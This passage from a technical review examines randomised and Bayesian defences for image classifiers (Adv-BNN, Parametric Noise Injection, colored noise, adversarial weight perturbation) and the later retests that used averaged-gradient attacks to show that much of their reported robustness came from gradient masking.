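A weight with mean 0.30 and spread 0.05 might be 0.33 on one pass and 0.26 on the next. The class probabilities differ a little between passes, so the network averages them over several passes and predicts the class with the highest average. Liu and colleagues found 10 to 20 passes sufficient.

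Bayesian neural networks are named after Bayes' rule. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights assumed before seeing any data. Bayes' rule uses the training data to update the prior into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the training labels well. Nobody can compute the posterior of a deep network exactly, so Adv-BNN approximates it with variational inference, which assumes an independent Gaussian for every weight and adjusts the means and spreads to match the posterior as closely as possible. Liu and colleagues admit that independence is a poor assumption for convolutional networks, where the weights within a filter are highly correlated.

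### The objective

Ordinary variational training fits the labels of clean images. Adv-BNN replaces each clean image with the worst permitted alteration of it. Written as a minimum, the objective is

$$\min_{\mu,\sigma}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[L(w,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_j\Big[\ln\frac{s_0}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac12\Big]$$

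The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution is from the prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and spread $s_0$. Without this term, training could shrink every spread to zero, which would remove the noise and leave an ordinary network. The factor λ, at most 1, weakens the term for small datasets or large networks.

We can work out how much noise each weight ends up with. Let $h_j$ be the average curvature of the attacked loss with respect to weight $j$, holding the attacked images fixed. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_j$ to zero gives

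$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{N h_j}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{s_0^2}$$

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Liu and colleagues used $s_0 = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$. A weight that barely affects the loss keeps a spread of 0.05, while one for which the loss has a curvature of 1 ends up near 0.0045. Training thus puts most of the noise on the weights that affect the loss least, which fixed-size Gaussian noise cannot do.

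The order of the maximum and the average also matters. In Adv-BNN, one alteration δ has to raise the loss on average over all draws of the weights. If the attack and the update shared a single draw, the attack could tailor δ to that draw, and training would minimise a larger quantity:

$$\max_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_w\big[L(w, x+\delta, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_\delta L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

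The left side is the realistic threat to a network that stays random at test time.

### When the algorithm draws the weights

For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

1. Draw a complete set of weights from the current means and spreads, and take one PGD step against the network with those weights.
2. Repeat this until the attack has taken ten steps, drawing a new set of weights each time.
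3. Fix the attacked images and draw an eleventh set of weights for the update step.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images with these weights and add the divergence from the prior.
5. Adjust the means and spreads by gradient descent. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the drawn weight, the gradient for the mean is $g_j$ and the gradient for the spread is $z_j g_j$, each with a contribution from the divergence term.

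Adv-BNN therefore draws fresh weights when crafting adversarial inputs, when updating the model, and at test time. Fresh draws normally break the match between the crafting and update steps, but redrawing at every attack step largely restores it, because the attack then searches, at least roughly, for the input with the highest average loss over weight draws. A fresh draw in the update gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that same average loss, so Danskin's theorem supports the update to the extent that the attack finds this input. However, ten attack steps with one draw each are a rough way to find it, and the retest depended on this weakness.

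### The reported gains

Liu and colleagues trained VGG networks, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-143, a subset of ImageNet with 18,073 training images at 64×64 pixels. They used a smaller network for STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images at 96×96 pixels. The training attacks limited perturbations to 8/256 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and to 0.01 on ImageNet-143. The test attack took 20 PGD steps, again with the randomised networks drawing new weights once per step.

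The table gives accuracy in percent at each attack size. Attack sizes assume colour values from 0 to 1, so 0.035 is about 9/255.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7 | 68.7 | 45.4 | 26.9 | 18.6 |
| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2 | 46.7 | 27.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
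| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 |

| Dataset | Training | No attack | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-143 | Adversarial training | 48.7 | 37.6 | 23.0 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-143 | Adv-BNN | 47.3 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 |

These are large gains for a small loss of clean accuracy. The other baselines included an undefended network, a Bayesian network trained only on clean images, and Random Self-Ensemble, which adds Gaussian noise to layer inputs. The Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than the undefended one, so random weights alone did not protect it.

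Liu and colleagues also checked whether their attack was too short. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy, and they concluded that extra effort would barely help an attacker. The result supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because each step still followed the sign of a gradient computed from a single draw of the weights.

Suppose that, for one colour value, the gradient from a single draw of the weights has the correct sign 55% of the time, and that the attack moves in steps of a quarter of the limit, as in a typical CIFAR-10 setting. The value drifts back and forth across its permitted range, and the long-run probability of finding it $k$ steps from the centre in the harmful direction is proportional to $(0.55/0.45)^k$, for $k$ from −4 to 4. Its average position is only 32% of the way to the harmful limit, whether the attack runs for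 100 steps or 1,000. If the attacker averages the gradients from 40 draws before taking the sign, and the gradient noise is Gaussian, the sign is right 79% of the time and the average position rises to 91%. Running more steps therefore does not make up for using too few draws per step.

### The 2019 retest

In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) applied this remedy. He first reproduced the STL-10 results from the published code and trained networks, then replaced the single-draw gradient with an average over several draws at each PGD step, which is the basic form of the averaged-gradient attack. He ran the attacks for 150 steps, as more steps did not make them more successful, and averaged 40 passes for each prediction. He could not test CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code.

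He also retuned ordinary adversarial training and trained another Adv-BNN using averaged gradients in its attack step. The ordinary network has no random weights, so averaging would make no difference to it.

| Training | No attack | 0.035, single draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, single draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
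| Adv-BNN trained on averaged gradients | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN was about as robust as the retuned baseline at 0.035 and weaker at 0.07. Two corrections produced this result, and combining the two papers' figures separates them:

| Adv-BNN's lead over adversarial training, in points | 0.035 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | +10.2 | +14.1 |
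| Effect of the stronger attack on Adv-BNN | −7.3 | −12.5 |
| Effect of retuning the baseline | −3.2 | −3.8 |
| After both corrections | −0.3 | −2.2 |

The stronger attack accounts for most of the change, and it is hard to dispute because anyone who has the means and spreads of the weights can average gradients over sampled weights. The lower figures are therefore better estimates of Adv-BNN's robustness.

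The second correction, retuning the baseline, is more debatable because it raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy from 63.2% to 53.9%, six points below Adv-BNN. At 0.035, Adv-BNN matches the retuned network under attack and classifies more clean images correctly. Compared with the original baseline, it is 2.9 and 1.6 points more accurate under attack but 3.3 points less accurate on clean images. Adv-BNN thus seems to offer a slightly different compromise between clean and robust accuracy, with no clear gain overall. Zimmermann concluded that there "appears to be no strong evidence for higher robustness".

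Zimmermann's last network bears most directly on noise in the attack step. It differs from the original Adv-BNN chiefly in its training attack, which follows a less noisy gradient. With this change, robust accuracy under the averaged test rose by 0.9 points at 0.035 and 4.8 points at 0.07, while clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points. That is what one would expect if the noisy gradients had merely weakened the training attack. The network also beat the retuned baseline by 0.6 and 2.6 points at almost the same clean accuracy, but he cautioned that the choice of training settings could explain such a small advantage.

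Even the averaged attack may overstate the robustness of these networks. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, point out that a Bayesian network predicts from its average probabilities, so an attacker should raise the loss of the average prediction instead of the average loss. These two goals can favour different images. Suppose a two-class network is sampled three times, and one altered image gives the correct class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.001. The average loss is 2.31, but the average probability is 0.66, so the network still classifies the image correctly. If a second altered image gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 in every sample, the average loss is only 1.20, but the network misclassifies it. Maximising the average loss would select the first image, so the attack would fail even though the second image would have succeeded.

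*Learn2Perturb* (2020) later tested Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10, averaging over 80 draws at every PGD step. It measured 51.19% robust accuracy for Adv-BNN and 53.34% for its own method, which adds learned noise inside the network. So Adv-BNN withstands many averaged attacks on CIFAR-10, as one would expect of an adversarially trained network. But both defences are randomised, so the comparison cannot show whether the random weights contributed anything. Feng and colleagues raise the same doubt about the robustness that remained after Zimmermann's test.

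### The claim that the average gradient vanishes

Adv-BNN combined random weights with adversarial training, but other work argued that a Bayesian network could resist gradient-based attacks without adversarial training. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that under ideal conditions the gradient of the loss averages to zero over the posterior. Each network drawn from the posterior may be easy to attack, but the networks' gradients point in different directions and cancel out.

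The argument starts from the idea that natural images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs. A network that classifies everything on the slice perfectly has zero loss everywhere on it, so moving along the slice cannot raise the loss, and any harmful gradient must point out of it. The training data do not determine what a network does off the slice. For each network with an outward gradient $v$, there is another with the same outputs on the slice and gradient $-v$. If the posterior gives both the same probability, the outward gradients cancel when averaged over the posterior.

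The existence of such pairs does not by itself guarantee that the posterior weights them equally. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, described the earlier result as a conjecture on this point and proved a version of it for infinitely wide networks. With independent Gaussian priors on the weights, such a network becomes a Gaussian process, a model whose average prediction is a weighted sum over the training images:

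$$m(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x\cdot x_i,\; x\cdot x)$$

The function $k$ measures similarity, and the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the training data. (The similarity also depends on $x_i\cdot x_i$, which stays constant as $x$ moves.) Suppose all the data lie in a flat subspace, and let $v$ be a direction at right angles to it. Writing $k_1$ and $k_2$ for the derivatives of $k$ with respect to its two arguments, the change in the average prediction along $v$ is

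$$v\cdot\nabla m(x) = \sum_i c_i\big[k_1\,(v\cdot x_i) + 2k_2\,(v\cdot x)\big] = 0$$

Both dot products are zero because $x$ and every $x_i$ lie in the subspace. In two dimensions, for example, the data might lie on the line where both coordinates are equal. The direction $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to that line, so each term in the sum is zero.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested this case with networks of one hidden layer. With 16 hidden neurons, the average gradient off the line was 0.056 for one of their Bayesian networks and 0.434 for an ordinary one. With 512 neurons, the averages fell to 0.013 and 0.123. The Bayesian gradient was much smaller at both widths, but the ordinary network's gradient also shrank with width.

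The result assumes an infinitely wide network, independent Gaussian priors, the exact posterior, and data in a flat subspace. The loss must also be close to zero on the data, or gradients along the subspace remain. Bortolussi and colleagues expect gradients to cancel approximately on curved data, since distant training images usually have little influence on a prediction. None of this applies to Adv-BNN, which uses a finite network, approximates the posterior crudely and trains on attacked images.

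A zero gradient also does not guarantee that a network is robust. The theorem applies to points within the subspace, but a PGD attack with a random start begins outside it, where the average gradient need not vanish. A vanishing gradient can also be mere gradient masking. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) cited uninformative gradients as the reason to develop gradient-free attacks, and noted that the theory covered only exact posteriors. Bortolussi and colleagues did try one gradient-free attack, which was less effective against their Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones.

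The first experiments seemed to support the theory. On MNIST, with changes of at most 0.1, Carbone and colleagues reported 97.0% robust accuracy under PGD for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior given enough time. Random changes of the same size reduced accuracy further, to 85.0%. In three of their four comparisons, the random attack did more damage than either gradient attack. They took this as confirmation that gradients had become useless to the attacker, but it is also a classic symptom of gradient masking.

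### Tests from 2024 onward

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these experiments and found that the attacks were faulty. The networks produced such large scores that numerical overflow turned many gradients into zeros. The code also applied softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, to numbers that were already probabilities. With ten classes, this turns complete certainty into a probability of 23%, so the loss the attack relies on is far too flat. After correcting these faults and attacking the loss of the average prediction, they measured accuracies under 40-step PGD of 2.19% for the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network and 0.07% for a variational one, for which Carbone and colleagues had reported 93.8%.

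The drop overstates the effect of the corrections because the retest used a limit of 0.3, while the original experiments used 0.1. The same paper also reports results at a fixed limit of 0.3 for a Bayesian defence that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. Correcting the attack lowered that defence's robust accuracy from 3.64% to 0.04%.

Feng and colleagues then used four methods to train their own Bayesian networks on clean images. They attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD, using ten weight draws per step, and averaged each prediction over 100 draws. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small clothing images.

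| Training | MNIST, 0.3, small network | FashionMNIST, 0.1, small network | CIFAR-10, 8/255, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.57 | 6.73 | – |
| Dropout at test time | 0.52 | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| Variational, mean and spread per weight | 0.64 | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Variational, fitted to the network's outputs | 0.60 | 5.45 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary | 1.10 | 8.02 | 4.74 |

No Bayesian method gave meaningful protection. At smaller limits the results varied widely with the random seed and training settings, but the Bayesian networks again had no marked advantage. These tests do not contradict the theorem, as Feng and colleagues say, because it describes an infinitely wide network. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had only about 100,000 weights, and larger ones would have taken too much computation to train. The tests do refute the hope that practical Bayesian networks are close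 enough to the ideal to share its robustness.

A Bayesian network might still be useful if it became less certain under attack, since a system could then decline to answer. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing clean and attacked images in equal numbers and rejecting the least certain predictions first. On their scale, random rejection scores 50% and the worst possible detector scores 12.5%. An attack aimed at both accuracy and uncertainty brought the three CIFAR-10 networks down to about 20%, so they tended to reject clean images and keep attacked ones. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network still scored 60% on MNIST, so a better posterior may help, but the same network scored only 41% on FashionMNIST. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) likewise found that attacks could raise a variational network's uncertainty on ordinary MNIST digits until that uncertainty was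 nearly useless for telling digits from unfamiliar images.

Feng and colleagues also object to calling Adv-BNN Bayesian. Variational inference approximates the posterior for a fixed dataset, and Adv-BNN keeps replacing that dataset with new attacked images, so its means and spreads no longer describe the posterior of the original model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, address this by putting the attack into the probability model itself. They treat the attacked image $x'$ as an unobserved variable and define the probability of a label as

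$$p(y\mid x,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x,\theta)}\big[p(y\mid x',\theta)\big]$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case with one deterministic attack and one set of weights. The same θ appears in the attack and the prediction, so the attacks on each candidate network are computed against that network. In weight-noise terms, this is a shared draw, whereas Adv-BNN looks for one perturbation that works against the average of many draws.

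## Learned noise on the weights: Parametric Noise Injection

Adv-BNN learns a separate amount of noise for every weight. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), also from 2018, learns one amount for each layer. PNI raised accuracy under PGD by almost seven points on CIFAR-10, but researchers who retested it on ImageNet in 2022 attributed such gains mainly to gradient masking. Some researchers had tried the simpler method of adding noise to already trained networks, and they disagreed about whether it helped.

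### Noise on finished networks

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of trained networks before classifying each image. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.3%. They reported that the noise increased the networks' resistance to attack by as much as 74.2%.

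Their main attack, which Carlini and Wagner devised, looks for the smallest overall change that makes a network prefer a chosen wrong label. The attacker sets a lead κ, the margin by which the wrong label's score must beat all the others. With κ = 0 the attack stops as soon as the label flips. Zhou and colleagues computed the attacks on the noise-free network and then tested the images on noisy copies. The CIFAR-10 results were:

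| Required lead κ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy without noise (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy with noise (%) | 69.7 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 7.1 |

The protection is impressive at κ = 0 and nearly gone at κ = 5, where the changes are only about half as large again. A rough model explains most of this. Suppose the weight noise shifts the wrong label's lead by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $s$. The image then returns to its correct class with probability $\Phi(-\kappa/s)$. The 8.9% at κ = 5 implies that $s$ is about 3.7, which predicts 0.35% at κ = 10, close to the measured 0.2%. At κ = 0 the model predicts 50%, and the higher measured figure suggests that many of these images sit in small pockets surrounded by the correct class. (The 7.1% at κ = 20 doesn't fit the model, and I see no obvious reason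 for it.)

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) came to the opposite conclusion in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. Their method randomly drops some of a network's activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. In an appendix, they also added Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 network. They tried several noise levels, but none significantly improved robustness, and accuracy under attack fell as the noise grew.

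Dhillon and colleagues attacked by averaging the noisy network's gradient over many draws and taking one step of the full permitted size. Zhou and colleagues ignored the noise in their attack and, at κ = 0, stopped at the first image that fooled the network. The early stop probably matters more than ignoring the noise. When Dhillon and colleagues tested activation pruning with a many-step attack and changes of at most 4/255, images computed on the unpruned network left 50.8% accuracy, while images computed on the pruned network, with ten draws per step, left 76.7%. So an attack that ignores the randomness can be the stronger of the two, provided it uses the full permitted change. Zhou and colleagues note that activation pruning also failed against PGD with averaged gradients, which cut its accuracy to 0% at a limit of 0.031.

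Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, later tested the same noise level as Zhou and colleagues. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an already trained VGG-16 and attacked it with a version of Carlini and Wagner's method that accounts for the noise. Robustness did not improve, and at 0.02 the network's predictions were no better than chance. Only networks trained with the noise could tolerate more of it, and at 0.07 they became more robust but lost accuracy on clean inputs.

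In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) found that noise on the image alone protected an ImageNet network better than noise on the weights, even when the attacks were computed on the undefended network and so didn't account for the noise.

### One noise level per layer

PNI makes the noise part of training. He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, replace each value $v_{l,i}$ in layer $l$ with

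$$\tilde v_{l,i} = v_{l,i} + \alpha_l\,\eta_{l,i}, \qquad \eta_{l,i} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_l^2)$$

Here η is the noise, not the learning rate, and $\alpha_l$ is a coefficient that the network learns. The noise can be added to weights, activations or the input image, but weights are the default. Because $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the layer's values, $\alpha_l$ sets the noise relative to their spread. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the starting value $\alpha_l = 0.25$ gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.0125. A ResNet-20 needs only 20 coefficients.

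The optimiser learns α by gradient descent, like any weight, and treats each noise draw as a constant:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_l} = \sum_i \eta_{l,i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_{l,i}}$$

In ordinary training this drives α towards zero. The reason is the curvature penalty that small random noise adds to the average loss. If $h_i$ is the curvature with respect to weight $i$, the slope of the average loss with respect to α is roughly

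$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\alpha_l} \approx \alpha_l\,\sigma_l^2\sum_i h_i$$

Near a minimum of the training loss, the curvatures have a positive sum, so every update shrinks α by a small fraction. He and colleagues explain more simply that the optimiser removes the noise to fit the training data more closely. They exempted α from weight decay, which would have shrunk it further, but after ordinary training no coefficient exceeded 0.009.

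They therefore combined PNI with adversarial training, and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.5\,L(\tilde\theta,\, x,\, y) + 0.5\,L(\tilde\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The tilde marks noisy weights. The first version of *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) describes learning α as a game in which more noise strengthens the defence but lowers accuracy on clean images, so the optimiser should settle on a moderate level.

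The training attacks also use the noisy network. He et al. include the noise in the PGD formula, and the network draws new noise on every pass. PNI has noise in the attack step, fresh noise in the update step, and noise at test time, the same three places as Adv-BNN. The attack raises the loss for the label the network predicts for the clean image, which may differ from the true label.

He and colleagues also tried leaving the noise out of the attack step while keeping it in the update:

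| Training of ResNet-20 | Largest α | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with PNI | 0.009 | 92.11 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, noise in the update only | 5.856 | 71.00 | 18.11 |
| Adversarial, noise in the attack and the update | 0.771 | 84.89 | 45.94 |

The middle run broke down, so the gain of almost 28 points does not come from a controlled test of attack noise. One layer ended up with noise nearly six times the spread of its weights, which He and colleagues attribute to a probable gradient explosion. The comparison shows that PNI cannot learn its coefficients reliably without noise in the attack. The field still needs a test of whether attack noise makes a network more robust when the noise level is fixed and training is stable.

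There may be a more specific reason for the runaway coefficient. The gradient for α treats the attacked images as fixed, so α grows wherever extra noise lowers the loss on those images. If an image fools only one exact set of weights, almost any change to the weights spoils the attack, as Zhou and colleagues saw at κ = 0, so adding noise easily lowers the loss. Noise in the attack step makes the images less dependent on exact weights and so reduces this effect on α, but with one draw per PGD step it probably does not remove it.

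### Results on CIFAR-10

He et al. tested each ResNet-20 with seven-step PGD at 8/255, first with the noise on and then with it off. All the networks in the table had adversarial training, and the figures are percentages.

| Where PNI adds noise | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | Clean, noise off | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | – | 83.84 | 39.14 |
| Weights | 84.89 | 45.94 | 85.48 | 31.45 |
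| Layer outputs | 85.22 | 43.83 | 85.20 | 33.93 |
| Input image | 85.10 | 43.25 | 84.82 | 34.87 |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.12 | 43.57 | 84.88 | 33.23 |

With the noise on, models trained with weight noise were 6.8 points more accurate under attack than those trained with plain adversarial training, and about one point more accurate on clean images. Versions with more noise coefficients were even more accurate under PGD. In their published code, *CVPR 2019 PNI* (2019), He and colleagues list 48.40% for one coefficient per channel and 49.07% for one per weight, although using one per weight cut clean accuracy to 80.69%.

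In the noise-off columns, the network trained with PNI on its weights was 7.7 points less robust than the plain one, even though its clean accuracy was higher. He and colleagues repeated the test on seven networks of different depths and widths, and with the noise off, six of them did worse under PGD than their plain counterparts. Training with PNI had generally not made the weights themselves more robust. The advantage depended on noise at test time, when a single-draw attack is unreliable.

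He and colleagues recognised the problem and gave two arguments that gradient masking did not explain PNI's results. First, PGD stopped gaining after 40 steps, and PNI still led at 100. As with Adv-BNN, however, more steps don't make up for following a single noisy gradient at each step. Second, PNI showed none of the five symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed. For example, many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, and a large enough ε reduced accuracy to zero.

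These checks detect useless gradients well, but PNI's gradients are only noisy. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so more steps and a larger ε still help the attacker, though less than they should. He and colleagues also did not run a random search for adversarial examples, arguing that this check applies only when gradient attacks fail.

Comparisons with gradient-free attacks are also less informative for a random network, because the noise disrupts those attacks too. ZOO, which estimates gradients from small differences in the network's outputs, succeeded on 57.72% of 200 images against PNI, compared with nearly 80% against plain adversarial training. Dziedzic and Krishnan observed this disruption directly in another attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. For randomised networks, only about 20% of the starting images were still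 misclassified when the attack used them.

### Correlated noise

PNI draws the noise on each weight independently. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, let the noise on different weights move together. Their method, CNI, draws noise with covariance

$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^\top$$

The diagonal matrix Λ gives each weight its own independent noise, as in PNI. Each column of $V$ describes a pattern across many weights, and a single random number scales the whole pattern up or down. Training adjusts both matrices. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues used five columns for ResNet-20 and reported means and standard deviations over ten runs, again under seven-step PGD:

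| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PNI on weights | 82.84 ± 0.22 | 46.11 ± 0.43 |
| CNI on weights | 78.48 ± 0.41 | 48.84 ± 0.55 |
| CNI on layer outputs | 83.41 ± 0.14 | 45.47 ± 0.18 |

The PNI figure closely matches the original 45.94%, so the result is reproducible under that attack. With noise on the weights, CNI leads PNI by 2.7 points, far more than the variation between runs, but its clean accuracy is 4.4 points lower. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-4, clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 84.42% for CNI and 84.63% for PNI. Under ten-step PGD, CNI reached 55.76 ± 0.29% and PNI 53.34 ± 0.29%.

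Both methods look excellent beside plain adversarial training, which reached 38.58% on that larger network, but this baseline is suspiciously low. It is more than five points below the RobustBench figure for the same method, which was measured under the much stronger AutoAttack, though on an even bigger network. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best clean accuracy during training, which may have favoured versions that already suffered from robust overfitting.

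Their other tests also raise doubts. With many more PGD steps, the accuracy of the CNI ResNet-20 fell from about 49% to about 33%. Under attacks transferred from a separately trained CNI network, plain adversarial training had the highest accuracy, at 58.8%, against 54.6% for PNI and 54.1% for CNI. Transferred attacks don't need the target's gradients, so the target's noise cannot interfere with crafting them. The comparison is not quite fair, since the CNI source network probably resembles the noisy targets more than the plain one. Still, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues concluded that their results confirmed true robustness, without testing PGD with averaged gradients.

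*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) went further than PNI by applying correlated noise inside the network, and reported 71.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The current RobustBench leader has a similar score but uses a far larger network and far more training data, so the 71.4% result needs to be checked with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) lists this method and PNI among defences whose rough loss surfaces hinder gradient attacks.

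### The 2022 retest

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, used PNI to show that a defence can pass all five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from masking. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI, and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts, then repeated the attack with gradients averaged over 25 noise draws. They also fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on all 1,000 classes, and averaged gradients over five draws. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their networks.

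| Network and limit | PNI noise | No attack | PGD, single draw | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | None | 82.90 | 65.44 | – |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | Weights | 83.16 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | Layer outputs | 85.06 | 66.74 | 59.04 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | None | 78.12 | 50.94 | – |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | Weights | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | Weights, one α per weight | 79.76 | 63.40 | 48.00 |
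| ResNet-50, 4/255 | Layer outputs | 82.08 | 55.12 | 42.64 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | None | 65.04 | 27.24 | – |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | Some of the weights | 68.77 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

For weight noise at 4/255, the PNI network beat its baseline by 9.7 points under ordinary PGD but fell 6.4 points below it when the attack averaged gradients. The same reversal occurred in all 16 PNI networks that Popovic and colleagues trained. When the averaged attack took only one step, however, seven of the 16 still beat their baselines.

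All 16 also had higher clean accuracy than their baselines. Weaker adversarial training would produce higher clean accuracy and lower true robustness, and noise in the attack step weakens the training attack. The noise-off results of He and colleagues show the same combination. Conversely, when Zimmermann trained Adv-BNN on less noisy gradients, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. The clean half of PNI's loss would also push towards higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, so attack noise may not be the only cause.

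The case against PNI is weaker on CIFAR-10, where its original results come from. *Learn2Perturb* measured 48.65% accuracy for PNI under an averaged-gradient attack, and *Weight-Covariance Alignment* quotes 49.4% under ordinary PGD from the same work. If both figures describe the same network, averaging the gradients lowered PNI's accuracy by less than a point. But neither figure comes with a result for a plain adversarially trained network under the same attack, so they cannot show that the noise helped. Dziedzic and Krishnan included that baseline. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, adapted to the noise, PNI was level with plain adversarial training at most perturbation sizes and slightly ahead only at the largest.

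## Worst-case weight changes against random ones: Adversarial Weight Perturbation

PNI's gains depended on leaving the noise on at test time. Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP) alters the weights only during training, so the finished network is deterministic and AutoAttack can test it without averaging over noise draws. AWP uses a small weight change chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. It raised the robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 56.17%. When its developers used random noise instead of the worst-case change, they saw almost no gain.

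### Two maxima and a size limit

Wu, Wang and Xia (2020) introduced adversarial weight perturbation in *Revisiting Loss Landscape for Adversarial Robustness*, a later version of which appeared at NeurIPS as *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They first measured flatness by moving a trained network's weights along a random direction, computing fresh attacks at each point, and plotting the loss. The curve stayed flat while robust accuracy on training and test images was similar, and sharpened once the two diverged. The sharpening began after about epoch 120 of 200 with one learning-rate schedule and after about epoch 175 with another. They saw the same pattern in three network designs and on three datasets.

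A correlation does not show that flatness causes the smaller gap, so Wu and colleagues trained for flatness directly:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $v_l$ and $\theta_l$ are the weight change and the weights in layer $l$. The expectation is $\rho(\theta+v)$, the adversarial loss at the altered weights, so the objective equals $\rho(\theta)$ plus the worst-case measure of flatness. Each image has its own alteration $\delta$, but all images share one weight change $v$. Moving the maximum over $v$ inside the expectation would allow a different weight change for every image, which is a much harsher requirement.

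The limit γ is relative to the norm of each layer's weights, so rescaling a layer does not change its meaning. For example, a layer that connects 64 channels to 64 channels through 3×3 filters has 36,864 weights. If their typical size is 0.05, the layer's norm is $0.05\sqrt{36864} = 9.6$. With the usual γ of 0.005, the norm of the weight change can be at most 0.048. If the change is spread evenly, each weight moves by 0.00025, or half a percent of its size.

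### The algorithm

For each batch of images, AWP takes three steps:

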